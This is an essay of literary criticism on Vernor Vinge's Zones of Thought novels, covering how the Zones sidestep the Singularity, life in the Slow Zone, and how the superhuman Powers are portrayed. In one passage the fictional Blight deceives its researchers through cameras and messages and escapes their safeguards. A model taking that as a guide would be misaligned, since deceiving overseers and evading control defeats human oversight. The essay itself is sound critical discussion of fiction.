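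She may be right, but the weapon is weaker evidence than it seems, since people build dams on rivers they did not create. A maker would have had an obvious motive, though, because the Zones protect whoever lives in the lower ones. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* quotes a character who compares the Zones to an ocean, where ordinary beings swim in the abyss and the superior creatures at the surface can't easily reach that far down.

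### Why Vinge built it

Vinge explained the Zones in several interviews, most fully to Blaschke in 2003. He liked writing hard science fiction, and he also liked stories with the grand sweep of Olaf Stapledon, the British author whose novels cover billions of years. The wall across the future had made the two hard to combine, but he saw some obvious ways round it. One was a disaster big enough to throw civilisation back to a lower level of technology, which lets a writer mix old and new machines in a world that can still be described. Another was "the gimmick" of his space operas, the Zones, which "provide a very tunable restriction on progress".

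It is hard to control how much progress a disaster allows. The disaster has to be severe enough to prevent the Singularity, and its effects fade as the survivors rebuild, so a writer who wants a thousand years of stories needs one disaster after another. The Zones are permanent, and Vinge could choose how much progress to allow by choosing where to set a scene. He could put medieval armies and a starship in one chapter at the Bottom of the Beyond, or a rich, highly automated port higher up, at Relay.

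In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), the interviewer asked Vinge for the real reason we don't see advanced alien civilisations everywhere. He replied that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible" and that he had no idea what the true answer was. He used the Zones as a storytelling device rather than as a theory about the galaxy, and he went on believing the forecast they let him avoid in his fiction.

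Vinge told SFmag in 2012 that he wanted stories that did not need to confront the Singularity directly. *A Fire Upon the Deep* still has a great deal to do with the Singularity, but it avoids narrating the event from the inside.

### A time turned into a place

TV Tropes describes the Zones as the Singularity "turned sideways", a boundary in space instead of time. The wall that Vinge described in 1993 is a point in time. A planet's location hardly matters, because any planet with good enough computers reaches the wall sooner or later.

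In the Zones, the place decides what kind of mind can exist, and the date hardly matters. Vinge never settled when *A Fire Upon the Deep* happens. His notes start the story on 23 June 15988, but he chose that date more or less arbitrarily, so that he could keep track of events with calendar software. He thought the story had to happen at least about fourteen thousand years after 1988, and the review on Slashdot puts it 38,000 years in the future. The organisation that runs Relay is fifty thousand years old, and no such organisation could exist if every technological society reached the Singularity within a few centuries.

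Because the wall is a border in space, both sides of it exist at once and things can cross it. Refugees flee the Transcend with a weapon aboard their ship, and a dying Power leaves part of what it knows in Pham's head. The border also stays where it is, apart from the surges. Pham can look up at the Transcend, which he calls Heaven, and decide whether to go, whereas in a story about the near future the Singularity happens to the characters whether they want it or not. He has already gone from a medieval kingdom to starships, and from the Slow Zone to the Beyond, and Ravna sees that he would gladly sell himself to take the next step.

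Vinge could describe the approach to superintelligence in detail because he believed that, whatever came afterwards, "the runup to the event is not unknowable", as he told Ottinger. In the Beyond, that run-up is spread across space. A traveller heading outward passes through stages that a single planet would go through one after another, and the narrator can follow almost to the last of them.

The Zones block one step in the argument that led Vinge from a rejected story to the wall, the step where greater minds take over technical progress. Greater minds exist in this galaxy and invent things, but most of their machines fail in the lower Zones. Human affairs in the Slow Zone and much of the Beyond therefore still depend on what human-sized minds can think of. The previous step of the argument still holds, since no author can portray the thinking of a strongly superhuman mind, but the Zones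 let Vinge write stories in which he rarely has to try.

Clute compares Vinge with other writers who were rebuilding space opera around 1990, such as Iain M. Banks and Dan Simmons, and thinks only Vinge produced "a galactic architecture truly fit for stories to be told within". He may be a little hard on the others, but he is right to praise the architecture. SF Encyclopedia also praises the setting, which is vast but leaves room for human-scale action.

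### What it costs to put Earth in the Slow Zone

Vinge had little choice about where to put Earth. Readers have never seen anything outrun light, so Earth can't be in the Beyond. Under his law, a region without faster-than-light travel also lacks machine intelligence. If he had separated the two and allowed true artificial intelligence on Earth, Earth would have had its Singularity, and the Qeng Ho and his other human characters would probably have disappeared into it.

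So in the novels, the event Vinge expected before 2030 can never happen on Earth. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Walton calls nanotechnology, good computers and the like the "failed dreams". The stories depend on those dreams failing, though Vinge himself thought they would come true. If someone does build a superhuman machine on Earth, the novels' science will be outdated, like that of the old stories about canals on Mars, which people still read for other reasons.

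In 2007 Vinge told *Reason* that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and that governments would find it very hard to block. He added that it didn't happen in *A Deepness in the Sky*, "but not because of governments". Of the things that might prevent it in reality, he listed nuclear war first, followed by the less likely possibility that we build powerful enough hardware and "simply never figure out how to connect the parts". He thought most thoughtful sceptics had this second possibility in mind.

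People in the Slow Zone would be unable to tell the two explanations apart. Their engineers would build faster and faster computers, try every design they could think of, and never get a mind. After a few thousand years they would reasonably conclude that minds can't be built. The alternative is that the same design would become a mind if someone carried it far enough from the centre of the galaxy, but a Qeng Ho programmer could test this only by making a voyage of many thousands of years. Pham's captain suspected that conditions were better somewhere else, but he took his twenty ships in the wrong direction.

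## How two novels use the Slow Zone

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Ravna Bergsndot grew up in the Beyond and has always pitied the civilisations of the Slow Zone, who "could never know the glory" and might never learn the truth. Most of the novel is told from her side of the border, where the Slow Zone is a danger below her ship. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place inside the Slow Zone, among people who think its limits are the laws of nature.

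### The voyage of the Out of Band II

Ravna's rescue ship, the Out of Band II, is a "bottom lugger", a trading ship for work close to the border of the Slow Zone. Chapter 16 of the annotated edition describes its refit at Relay, where it gets broad spines for its faster-than-light ultradrive and the streamlined hull of a ramscoop, a ship that gathers its fuel from the thin gas between the stars. The border is hard to detect from a distance and harder to map. If the border shifted and left the ship a light-year or two inside the Slow Zone, the ramscoop would carry it out while the crew lay in coldsleep (suspended animation). They could come home as much as seven years later, badly out of date.

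Ravna tells Jefri, the boy she hopes to rescue, that the trip will take about thirty days. The distance is 21,000 light-years, so the ship would have to average 700 light-years a day. She adds that, because the border has been unusually active, there is about a one per cent chance that the trip will take more than sixty days.

A storm at the end of the route can double the length of the trip because speeds fall so steeply on the way down. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* gives the ship's speed as almost fifty light-years an hour as it leaves Relay and about thirty in the Middle Beyond. At the Bottom, the ship covers one light-year a day, so a storm that slowed thirty more light-years of the route to that speed would turn Ravna's thirty days into sixty. The ultradrive moves a ship in jumps, and the ship slows because its computers take longer to work out each one. This partly answers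 the consultant who doubted that Vinge had connected intelligence with faster-than-light travel.

Ravna never makes the voyage she planned. The Blight destroys Relay a week before the departure date, and the ship escapes with two of its spines beyond repair and its final checks unfinished. Workers were due to load gadgets for the rescue the day after the attack, and Vinge reminded himself in a note to make sure that they never did. A hundred decoy ships, half of them complete, should also have gone along. The biggest loss is the link to Relay, which handled two per cent of all traffic on the Beyond's main network. The ship was to have a connection of thirty kilobits a second, about the speed of a good home modem in the mid-1990s, to Relay's best strategists, but the attack leaves nobody there to answer.

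Vinge realised while drafting that the flight had to last many months, although he had written only a few scenes aboard the ship. He called the gaps "Lost Times" and filled them with retrospective summaries, which he found easy to write and which let him improve the characters. In his working notes, the damaged ship takes twenty-one days to cover the 20,000 light-years back to the galactic disc. It therefore spends most of the flight covering a small part of the distance.

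In one chapter the Slow Zone rises past the ship, and the crew is stuck until the border drops again. Clute calls the episode terrifying, and the delay comes while Jefri is in the middle of a war. In his notes, Vinge links the surge to the weapon on the refugee ship, which was already becoming active before Pham arrived. He hoped the cause would surprise most readers.

### What people are good for at the Bottom

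Even at Relay, with machines imported from the High Beyond, the automation can't judge messages about humans as well as Ravna can. The newsgroups that discuss the Blight carry more than 100,000 messages a day, and about a tenth of them concern humans. Programs filter out the repetition and some of the nonsense, but nobody matches Ravna at judging the rest, so her employer wants to keep her at Relay. She wants to go with the ship because a frightened human child at its destination will need someone who understands him immediately, and because little of the ship's automation will work there. The ship's memory will be limited too, so she has to choose which parts of Relay's library to bring.

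Chapter 37 shows what is left of the automation when they arrive. The main window gives a plain view of space without labels or diagrams. Ravna speaks to the ship, and when it doesn't respond at once, she punches at the keyboard.

The most dangerous failure is in navigation. An ultradrive changes a ship's position but not its velocity, so the crew has to match the planet's motion with ordinary engines. They thought they had done this three weeks earlier, but when they come out of their last long jump, the ship and the planet are closing at seventy kilometres a second instead of zero, perhaps because of a sign error in the software.

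Pham takes over. He makes the ultradrive jump a shorter distance than its standard interval, which brings the ship from twenty million kilometres away to about ten thousand. Then he runs the engines by hand. Their maximum acceleration is only 0.4 of Earth's gravity, so it takes five hours to lose seventy kilometres a second. By then the ship has gone hundreds of thousands of kilometres past the planet and must jump back. On the ground, an army is breaking through the walls of the castle where Jefri is living, and the Blight's fleet is less than fifty-three hours behind.

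Higher up, the ship would fly itself and Pham's skill would matter much less. But depending on people also causes problems. Blueshell, one of the two alien traders who own the ship, is a superb pilot who flew it out through the wreckage when Relay fell. Pham suspects him of causing the navigation error and orders him off the deck. Ravna suggests a bug. Neither can find out who is right, because the machines that might have helped them distinguish sabotage from a mistake no longer work properly.

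Vinge worried that readers wouldn't believe a ship sold as a bottom lugger could fail so badly at the Bottom, and he thought he might need to revise the Relay chapters to prepare them for it. I think the story makes the failure believable, because the ship leaves a week early, under attack and with broken spines.

Knowledge travels down much better than machines do. While still at Relay, Ravna sends Jefri better designs for the bows and flamethrowers of Steel, the Tinish ruler who is sheltering him. By chapter 37, both sides have cannon. The chief gunner of Woodcarver, Steel's enemy, has spent a hundred days learning how to make them, using a children's computer that Jefri's sister brought. Steel's guns, built from the ship's instructions, have three times the range of Woodcarver's and a quarter of the weight. Brown describes the novel as an epic fantasy quest with energy weapons instead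 of swords. At the end of the descent, some of the soldiers carry crossbows and axes.

### Thousands of years without a breakthrough

*A Deepness in the Sky* takes place long before this, probably by about thirty thousand years, though sources disagree. The Daily Omnivore's *A Deepness in the Sky* (2013) puts it twenty thousand years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The publisher's description in *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky* (2023) gives thirty thousand, and Clute says at least that. The novel's first chapter fits the larger figure. Humans have watched its strange star through telescopes for as long as they have been in space, and their record of the star's cycle goes back eight thousand years. This suggests the novel is set about eight thousand years from now. Adding thirty thousand gives 38,000 years from now, which is where the Slashdot reviewer placed *A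 Fire Upon the Deep*.

The star is called OnOff because it nearly goes out for 215 years in every 250. Its one planet freezes, and the inhabitants, whom humans call Spiders, hibernate underground. They are only the third nonhuman intelligence that humans have found. Two fleets arrive hoping to profit from them. One belongs to the Qeng Ho, the traders among whom Pham Nuwen made his name, and the other to the Emergents, a harsh new power that has recently recovered from a dark age. The Emergents attack the Qeng Ho and win, but both sides lose so much that neither can go home. They have to hide near the planet for decades, until the Spiders develop an industry that can repair starships.

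In *A Finite Future*, Walton compares their position to being stranded on a desert island with only what they brought and what survived the fighting. The Emergents had carried their supplies across twenty light-years. A call for help would take twenty years to travel that distance, and a rescue fleet travelling at 0.3 of the speed of light would need another sixty-seven.

Qeng Ho life has adapted to delays like these. Ezr Vinh is a nineteen-year-old apprentice whose family owns thirty ships in a dozen separate enterprises. He expects to see his parents again in "a century or three", but will have aged only ten or fifteen years, because everyone spends most of a voyage in coldsleep. In chapter 7 of the earlier book, Pham describes how the delays affected his career. He made and lost several fortunes, and the news spread so slowly that whole generations thought him a genius while others used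 his name to mean a fool.

Since days and years differ from planet to planet, the Qeng Ho measure time in seconds. Ezr has promised Trixia Bonsol, a linguist he loves, not to propose marriage more than once per megasecond, or roughly every twelve days. The Qeng Ho clock supposedly starts at the first Moon landing, but the lowest layer of its software counts from about fifteen million seconds later, on 1 January 1970, the zero point of the Unix operating system.

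The Qeng Ho have kept thousands of years of programs, and almost anything a customer needs already exists somewhere in the fleet's library. The job of a "programmer-archaeologist" is to find old code, learn its quirks and fit it together with other old code. Walton points out that the best Qeng Ho equipment, such as the tiny networked sensors that Pham learns to control with his thoughts, is nearly magical and is also the best anyone has ever achieved. The Qeng Ho have good medicine, coldsleep and ramscoops, but no machine translation and no way to copy a mind into a computer.

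Planets do worse than the traders. The *Publishers Weekly* review of *A Deepness in the Sky*, carried by Iowa City Public Library, mentions human societies old enough to have achieved greatness and collapsed several times. The Qeng Ho broadcast over their own network, and a fallen world that rebuilds its radios can learn from the broadcasts. The Emergents' speech is so close to the Qeng Ho broadcast standard that Trixia realises they recovered this way. She also hears turns of phrase that only people accustomed to owning others would use.

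Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a tribute from the day after Vinge's death, calls the Slow Zone an incubator, where civilisations have to develop slowly and become distinctive before they escape to regions with godlike machines. This describes the slow development in the novel well but is too hopeful about escape. Chapter 7 of *A Fire Upon the Deep* counts the Qeng Ho among a million "doomed civilizations" that could reach the Beyond only by luck, although they had settled thirty worlds in nearly three thousand years and were as grand a civilisation as the Slowness allowed.

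Noahpinion also reads *A Deepness in the Sky* as a novel about how progress happens. Its brilliant inventors need money and support from the military, whereas those in Vinge's earlier *The Peace War* are tinkerers in garages. The inventors in *Deepness* are Spiders, who are in the middle of a technological explosion like our twentieth century and have not yet reached the ceiling that the humans take for granted. Walton thinks the Spiders have the imagination of science-fiction readers, and the humans have been forced to learn better. Ezr specializes in the first centuries of technology, which his people call the Dawn Age, and he thinks no other time had "higher dreams or greater naïveté". He means our time, and some of those dreams are the ones Vinge expected to come true by 2030.

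### Brains in place of machines

The Emergents get something like artificial intelligence in the Slow Zone, where nobody can build it, through a process they call Focus. They infect a person's brain with a virus that once ravaged their home world. Technicians then use a device like a hospital MRI scanner to make the virus release toxins in chosen parts of the brain, and the victim becomes obsessed with a single specialty. A Focused translator or programmer is brilliant, tireless and hardly interested in anything else, including freedom. The Emergents give the Focused work that we would give to computers. When the Spiders discover the humans, they take the Focused for artificial intelligences in revolt, a reasonable mistake that makes little moral difference.

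Focus tempts Pham, who is hiding in the fleet as a boastful old man of no importance. For centuries he has dreamed of an interstellar empire that would stop worlds from collapsing, but he has never had the means to hold one together across such distances. He thinks it might work with enough Focused managers. He gives up the idea after Ezr confronts him and he understands what Focus does to its victims. In the Beyond he could have bought automation good enough to do the managers' work, without Focusing anyone.

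### The wrong direction

*So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* says that each of the two novels stands alone and gives depth to the other. Nobody in *A Deepness in the Sky* mentions the Zones, because nobody knows about them. Someone who reads it first will find a story about traders, slavers and aliens that ends fairly happily. Pham and the Spiders defeat the Emergents' leaders, and Pham plans to free the Focused throughout Emergent space, then travel towards the centre of the galaxy to find whoever made the OnOff star's oddities.

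Those oddities include four solid diamond asteroids, and cavorite, a substance on the Spiders' planet that defies gravity. No human technology comes close to them, and the system seems to have come from the direction of the core. Stars are also closer together there, so an old civilisation would have had more neighbours and more energy. Given what Pham knows, it's a good argument. Readers of the other novel know that thought fails near the core and that what he wants lies in the opposite direction.

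Walton argued in *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (Reactor, 2008) that Vinge's novel is a tragedy only because it is a prequel. The other examples she could think of relied on history or myth, where the audience already knows the ending, while Vinge used an entirely invented universe. Her later essay adds that the book is cheerful in itself, and that Pham will reach the Beyond anyway. He arrives there as a frozen corpse in a wreck, and the salvagers at Relay revive him.

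The two novels differ about Pham's past. In chapter 7 of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Pham says that he has lived sixty-seven years and that another captain thought of going to the core. In the prequel he is several centuries old, a founding hero of the modern Qeng Ho, and going to the core is his own idea. The story can explain the differences, because Pham died violently and froze by accident, which destroys memory. He is unsure even whether his last captain was a woman.

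### When the border moves

At the end of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Pham's weapon spreads the Slow Zone across thousands of light-years, just as the earlier surge had caught one ship in it. EBSCO describes the result as a temporary setback to a large part of the galaxy's advanced civilisation, which understates trillions of deaths. The fall of Relay, much earlier in the book, shows what happens to people when the technology they depend on fails. The Blight's sabotage disables the antigravity fabric under the docks. The artificial sea drains away, the ground tears apart, and hundreds of people who tried to fly to safety fall towards the planet a thousand kilometres below. When the Slow Zone spreads, every city and habitat it reaches that depends on such technology loses it.

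The surge also saves the Tines' planet. The Blight's fleet had been little more than two days away, but now thirty light-years of ordinary space separate it from Ravna and the children. Crossing that distance at 0.3 of the speed of light would take a century, and the fleet apparently has to build ramscoops before it can set out.

*The Children of the Sky* begins a few years later. Unlike the Qeng Ho, the survivors know what the limit is and what they have lost. Vinge imagined that operating the Out of Band II after the surge might be like flying by hand an Airbus A320, which relies heavily on its computers. The crippled ship still has its weapons and technical archives, and Ravna wants to use the archives to advance the Tines' technology enough for them to fight the fleet when it comes. She is also gradually waking the children who slept through their parents' escape.

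Many of the children come to hate Ravna's plan. Their parents were researchers from the High Beyond, and she offers them decades of hard work in a medieval country. Some form the Disaster Study Group, which holds that the approaching fleet is a rescue party and that the weapon was the real evil because it destroyed countless civilisations. They're wrong about the fleet, but their claim about the weapon is harder to dismiss, since the people it killed had no say in its use. Nevil Storherte, who leads the opposition, promises better medicine and can't deliver it. He persuades most of the children to make Ravna hand over administrator rights to the ship, though she secretly keeps a higher level of access.

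Then the border moves again. For a few minutes the Tines' planet is in the Beyond, and the ship's instruments estimate that the fleet has closed from thirty light-years away to within twenty. At the speed the Out of Band II made when it left Relay, those ten light-years would take twelve minutes, so the fleet must have been flying in conditions at least as good as Relay's. This saves the fleet about thirty-three years of travel. Nevil's deputy sees the record because his side controls the ship at the time. When the novel ends, Ravna has the ship back and a rich Tinish industrialist as a partner, but she still thinks the fleet is thirty light-years away.

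## How the novels show the Powers of the Transcend

The fleet Ravna fears is a remnant of the Blight, but she never meets the Blight itself. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* she talks to one Power, Old One, and only through a man it uses to speak. Vinge's plot needed one Power as a villain and another as an unreliable ally, so he had to find ways to portray these distant minds.

### The narrator quails

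Vinge (1992) opens *A Fire Upon the Deep* with "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." An omniscient narrator knows everything that happens and can enter any character's mind, but this one admits defeat before the first scene. SuperSummary's study guide to the novel reads the opening this way. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* instead reads it as Vinge asking himself how to write a book in which some of the characters are already past the Singularity.

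The confession is an old device, and Dante makes a similar one at the end of the *Paradiso*. A little later, Vinge reuses the phrase "the omniscient view" to describe the computer network in the human researchers' laboratory, which takes in everything that goes on there but is hardly conscious. In this novel, seeing everything evidently doesn't mean understanding it, and the narrator may only be able to see.

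The narrator quails at the task of description but goes ahead anyway. The researchers follow recipes from the archive, which produce a network that outgrows them almost without their noticing. Vinge begins with two small programs at the edge of the new mind, copies of the researchers Sjana and Arne, whose son Jefri Ravna later sets out to rescue. The copies hide by spreading themselves thinly across the machines, and on some of them they shrink until they almost remember being human. One copy pities the humans because they will all die. The other answers, "Poor us; we will not." When the growing Power passes near them, their thoughts stop for a moment. Readers can follow the copies' frightened conversation, even though neither the copies nor the readers could understand the Power itself.

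Vinge conveys the Power's speed with numbers. Within about ten seconds, the laboratory changes more than human civilisation does in ten thousand years, a rate more than thirty billion times as fast. He describes almost nothing of the change itself, apart from mould curling out of the walls.

Vinge eventually writes from the Blight's point of view, though he wrote in his notes, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" He needed readers to know that the Blight had blown up one escaping ship and believed that this had ended the danger, and nobody left at the laboratory could report it. The narrator therefore tries to translate the Blight's experience into human terms. The newborn Blight feels things "more, and less, than a human might feel", so the narrator suggests "Try emotions" and goes through elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief, with a sentence or two on each.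 When the mood settles, the narrator offers "triumph" as the human word for it, then decides that "simple hunger" might be more accurate.

### A customer at Relay

For most of the novel, Vinge shows the Powers from the outside, and his characters know them by their effects on other things. Ravna learns about Old One in chapter 7 from her boss, Grondr. He tells her that one customer has been taking a growing share of Relay's capacity for twenty days, and that the share reached almost five per cent that afternoon. Over the last hundred hours, distant users have used the archive more than local ones, and ninety per cent of the distant requests came from a single account. The general in "Bookworm, Run!" learned about Norman in a similar way, from a log.

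Old One can outbid anyone in the Middle Beyond, but Grondr would rather not have its business. Relay depends on its ordinary customers, who will still be there when Old One has gone, and he can't think of any payment from a Power that would keep its value long enough. Ravna wonders how to turn a Power away. Vinge writes the scene as a comedy about an awkward client. He gives the size of Old One's curiosity in percentages but doesn't say what Old One does with the answers.

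The Blight's effects are nastier. Blueshell, one of the alien traders, was on the human world of Straum soon after the Blight took control. He tells Ravna that certain officers there had changed, as if they were "somebody's, um, fingers". When the Blight's fleet destroys Relay's main transceivers, Ravna sees blots of darkness that seem to shine in the back of her head. The transceivers are light-years away, so the light of their destruction will not arrive for years. Blueshell explains that most of the energy went into a faster-than-light surge strong enough to tickle her optic nerves. Ravna expected bright flashes like those in the adventure stories she has read, but the blots feel like a defect in her eyesight.

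### Applied Theology

Over a very long time, the inhabitants of the Beyond have collected observations of this kind and turned them into an academic subject called Applied Theology. The name fits beings whom Clute describes as gods "or creatures we easily confuse with gods". Ravna reckons that perhaps a third of the subject is about how to work near the Powers without being destroyed.

The scholars classify the Powers. Grondr's people think Old One is a variant of "Type 73", a pattern that is rarely malicious, and they know which race it came from. They call a Power that preys on the Beyond a perversion, and they classify perversions too.

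Vinge first tests this knowledge in chapter 8, when Pham asks how the researchers on Straum could have been so careless, given that they had put their laboratory far away and could stop whenever the work departed from the records. Ravna does not know the details, but she reconstructs them from a hundred similar cases. The recipe would have come in more or less intelligible steps. The early machines would have behaved well. Later ones, near or beyond human complexity, would have leaked onto the laboratory's network and distorted what people saw there. Cautious staff would have looked incompetent, and false alarms would have persuaded the others to build cleverer devices with fewer safeguards.

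The prologue shows that her answer is mostly right. The Blight did lie to the researchers, through every camera and every message from home. Her one large mistake is to assume that the researchers never had a chance. Blueshell corrects her by telling her that a few of them suspected the truth and planned to escape with a missing piece of the recipe.

The second test is a forecast about the Blight. By chapter 16 it has stopped spreading, as was widely expected. Posters on the newsgroups say that it is settling into middle age, and Relay's profits from the panic are falling. Old One, speaking through Pham, has agreed that there are natural limits to the Blight's growth. Relay falls that evening. Most observers had classified the Blight as a "Class Two" perversion, but Old One's dying message is that it is something else, very old and very big.

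So the scholars can explain a disaster afterwards, but neither they nor another Power can predict what a living Power will do. Ravna had warned Pham about this, asking how long a fish would have to study to understand human motivation. She admitted the analogy wasn't good but called it the only safe one. She told him that people have done charitable, sadistic and genocidal things to animals, and that each of these has a million elaborations in the Transcend.

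### Speaking through Pham

Old One talks with Ravna through an "Emissary Device", which is Pham's body. The Power needs a large share of Relay's transmitting equipment to operate it. The best of these scenes comes in chapter 16, on an artificial beach at sunset. Ravna is celebrating the coming voyage with the two traders when Pham walks up and says that he owes her an apology. She thinks she is talking to Pham until Blueshell, one of the traders, loses track of the conversation and asks who this is, and she sees on her display that a single customer has seized three of the transceivers.

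Speaking through Pham's body, Old One apologises for its lack of charm. It is relying on the body's own instincts while it tries to stay alive somewhere in the Transcend. Pham drools, and his eyes lose focus. Old One tells Ravna that conflict among the Powers has "more angles than anything down here", that it had taken the Blight for a pitiful cur, and that the Blight is now eating it alive. Then it puts what help it can into Pham's head, and he collapses.

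The novel calls what remains "godshatter". During the voyage Pham sits for hours in front of a display, going through the news faster than any human could consciously read it. When Ravna asks, he says that the godshatter is studying the ships behind them, but that he doesn't know the details because his self-awareness is "on vacation" at such times.

SuperSummary describes an earlier case. Ravna proposes sending the Tines instructions for useful inventions, and Pham, in his first coherent words since Relay, says to start with guns and radios. He adds that this worked on Canberra, the medieval world where he grew up. She asks why those two, and he goes quiet again. The advice might come from a dead Power, or from a man who remembers what traders did to his own planet. Pham can't tell which, and Vinge got a good deal of suspense out of his uncertainty.

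### Eleven years

Grondr's people named Old One partly as a joke, because they had known it for eleven years and Powers rarely stay in communication for more than five or ten. Nobody in the Beyond is sure what happens to Powers after that. They may lose interest, grow into something else, or die. Thousands of the explanations in circulation supposedly come from Powers themselves.

Ravna prefers a simple explanation for why Powers vanish. It extends to them the comparison Vinge made between animals and humans in 1993. Races like ours reach the limits of their Zone within a few thousand years. In the Transcend, change has no such limit, and a newly made mind can outgrow its makers so fast that it destroys them. By that reasoning Old One has already had a long life, because if it thinks a million times faster than a person, eleven years come to eleven million years of thought. One of Vinge's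 consultants wondered whether the Powers really vanish or only become less and less comprehensible, and the novel leaves this open.

The short lives of the Powers also help the plot. Powers don't last long enough to become a permanent government of the lower Zones, and an organisation as old as Relay can treat each one as a temporary customer. The Blight, which ruled five billion years ago and has come back, is frightening partly because it is an exception.

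### Out of the story

In these novels, whole civilisations become Powers. Clute writes that peoples of the upper Beyond have a habit of transcending and so "disappearing from the realms of story beneath them". In *A Finite Future*, Walton says this event would otherwise have meant the end of all stories. Vinge has it happen repeatedly, to one people at a time, while everyone else carries on trading.

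Vinge lets the reader come close to superhuman intelligence once, in chapter 8, when Ravna takes Pham to The Wandering Company, a traders' bar at Relay. Some of the customers come from the High Beyond and wear headbands that link their minds to computers. The links don't work well at Relay's level, but most of the visitors refuse to give them up. Ravna steers Pham towards a table of them, thinking he should talk to creatures who "teetered on the edge of transsapience", meaning intelligence greater than human. He touches her arm and asks whether they could find some other humans first. There are none, and they end up with Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk, whose race is one of the very few to have stayed recognisably itself for more than a billion years.

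Pham still wants to go up. Ravna's account of what happens to peoples who try is that they become the Powers "or their prey".

### Are the Powers too human?

The two Powers who matter to the plot are easy to understand. The Blight wants to rule and panics when it finds that someone has robbed it. Old One haggles, sneers, apologises and wants revenge. The Blight fits the old model of the space-opera tyrant, although Vinge's 1993 essay said that minds like these would make our old models useless.

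Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related complaint in a mailing-list message of November 1996, *Re: Zones of Thought*, though he found the Powers too weak rather than too familiar. He wrote that Vinge could no more write a realistic Power than an amoeba could write a realistic human. A realistic Power, he argued, would not fade out after ten years or be surprised by the Blight. It would easily deduce what the weapon on the refugee ship was and where to find it, and it would see how to rewrite the Zones whenever it liked. Yudkowsky did not object to the Zones, which only assume that there is something about the universe we don't know. He found it ridiculous that there should be something the Powers don't know, and he thought the only reason for it was to make the novel work.

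In a January 1991 note to himself, Vinge wrote that the Blight must not learn that the weapon had escaped, so that it would be less well prepared near the Slow Zone. He then explained this within the story by having someone build blind spots into the Blight from the beginning.

The larger claim, that a Power would know everything it needed to know, is much weaker. Any mind needs evidence, however clever it is, and the archive had been off the networks for five billion years. Whoever made the weapon knew how to move the Zones, so someone in the novel can do what Yudkowsky demanded. The Powers may not be the greatest minds there have been. Walton allows for this in her review for Reactor, where she lists the godlike beings of the Transcend and adds, "and above that, who knows?"

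The Powers' familiarity is harder to excuse than their ignorance. One defence is that readers see only what reaches the lower Zones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* says more generally that the Powers stay relatively inscrutable and that Vinge avoids saying what they are up to beyond the bits of action we see. Vinge made the same point in his notes to chapter 7, writing that Powers only seem capricious "because of our small interface with them".

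The text directly supports this defence for Old One. The sneer and the lopsided smile belong to Pham's face. On the beach, Old One tells Ravna that helping her now will be a measure of something, breaks off, and says instead that "vengeance is a motive you would understand". It has picked the word "vengeance" for her benefit, as an adult might tell a small child that the car is thirsty, and nobody finds out what it was about to say.

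Another defence, also well supported by the novel, is that a Power is diminished when it acts below the Transcend. According to SuperSummary, Ravna comforts Pham with the story of Gods' Doom, in which a surge in the Zones killed some Powers and left others with human-level minds. Even in the Transcend, the agents that the Blight sends into the escaping ship's computers are less than human because the hardware is so primitive. This explains why, lower down, the Blight has to fight with fleets and with a few grams of sabotage material that drift in over weeks. The defence does little to explain the portrayal of Old One, who never leaves the Transcend.

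Neither defence covers the prologue, which takes place in the Transcend and has no intermediary except the narrator. Most of it is still defensible, because Vinge describes the Blight's goals but not the reasoning that serves them. A mouse can know what a cat wants without knowing how the cat will get it. When the Blight discovers the theft, "a million schedules were suddenly advanced", and Vinge describes none of them. Everybody at Relay knows that the Blight wants to spread, but the attack still surprises them.

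The goals of most Powers may be beyond us as well. Ravna thinks perversions are rare, and that virtually all Powers have better things to do than exterminate "cockroaches in the wild". A story told from the Beyond will be mainly about the few Powers that want something there, and its inhabitants have some chance of recognising what those Powers want. This reading fits the text best because it explains why we can understand the Blight's goals without treating the Blight as a typical Power.

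The list of emotions in the prologue remains a weakness. Horror and relief are a person's feelings, and Vinge warns the reader about them with "Try emotions" but doesn't replace them with anything stranger. Hunger is better, because creatures with almost no mind have it too. In a draft, Vinge went further and asked what emotion a fungus needs when it simply spreads. He cut the line because it clashed with his description of the weapon.

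## Other writers' ways round the same problem

In comments added to his 1993 essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that space adventures could now be grouped by how their authors deal with the plausibility of superhuman machines. He and his colleagues had "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines were possible or for keeping them "at a safe distance from our plots". He told Blaschke in the same year that readers can often spot where a hard science fiction author has used one of these tricks. Either superhuman minds have not emerged, or something forcibly keeps them out of the story, or something else constrains them. Without such a trick, he found it hard even to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not had its Singularity.

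Writers had a reason to keep superior beings out of their plots long before anyone worried about the Singularity. The novelist John C. Wright remarks in *The Death of Higher Beings in Science Fiction*, on his blog SciFiWright, that readers want the protagonist to solve the problem and feel cheated if a friendly genie does it. A good solution therefore has to account for the greater minds and leave human characters something important to do.

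### Minds that have not arrived

Vinge had used a disaster himself in *The Peace War* (1984). Scientists at a Californian weapons laboratory learn to enclose anything in an impenetrable sphere, called a bobble, and use the spheres to capture the world's armies. War and plagues kill most of humanity. The scientists set up the Peace Authority, which then keeps power by banning most research and any machine that uses much energy. By 2048 people in California travel by horse, while secretive craftsmen called Tinkers make better electronics than the Authority has. Half a century of suppression had kept technology at a level Vinge could describe.

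The Authority falls at the end of the book, and the disaster turns out to have delayed progress only briefly. In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), progress speeds up again until almost everyone on Earth vanishes in the twenty-third century. Time stops inside a bobble, so a few hundred people in bobbles miss the event and come out to what SF Encyclopedia compares to "an abandoned playground". Most of the novel takes place fifty million years later. The survivors, none of whom saw what happened, still argue over whether humanity was murdered or became something greater. Bobbles let Vinge move his characters past the Singularity without narrating it, but leave him with a tiny cast and an empty planet, which is no good for space opera.

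Frank Herbert used a religious ban instead of a disaster to keep thinking machines out of *Dune* (1965). A revolt against the machines ended some ten thousand years before the story, and the religion that came out of it forbids anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind. People do the machines' work instead. Mentats train to calculate and reason like computers, and the navigators of the Spacing Guild take a drug that lets them foresee a safe course between the stars. They resemble the Focused in *A Deepness in the Sky*, except that most of them have some choice about their role.

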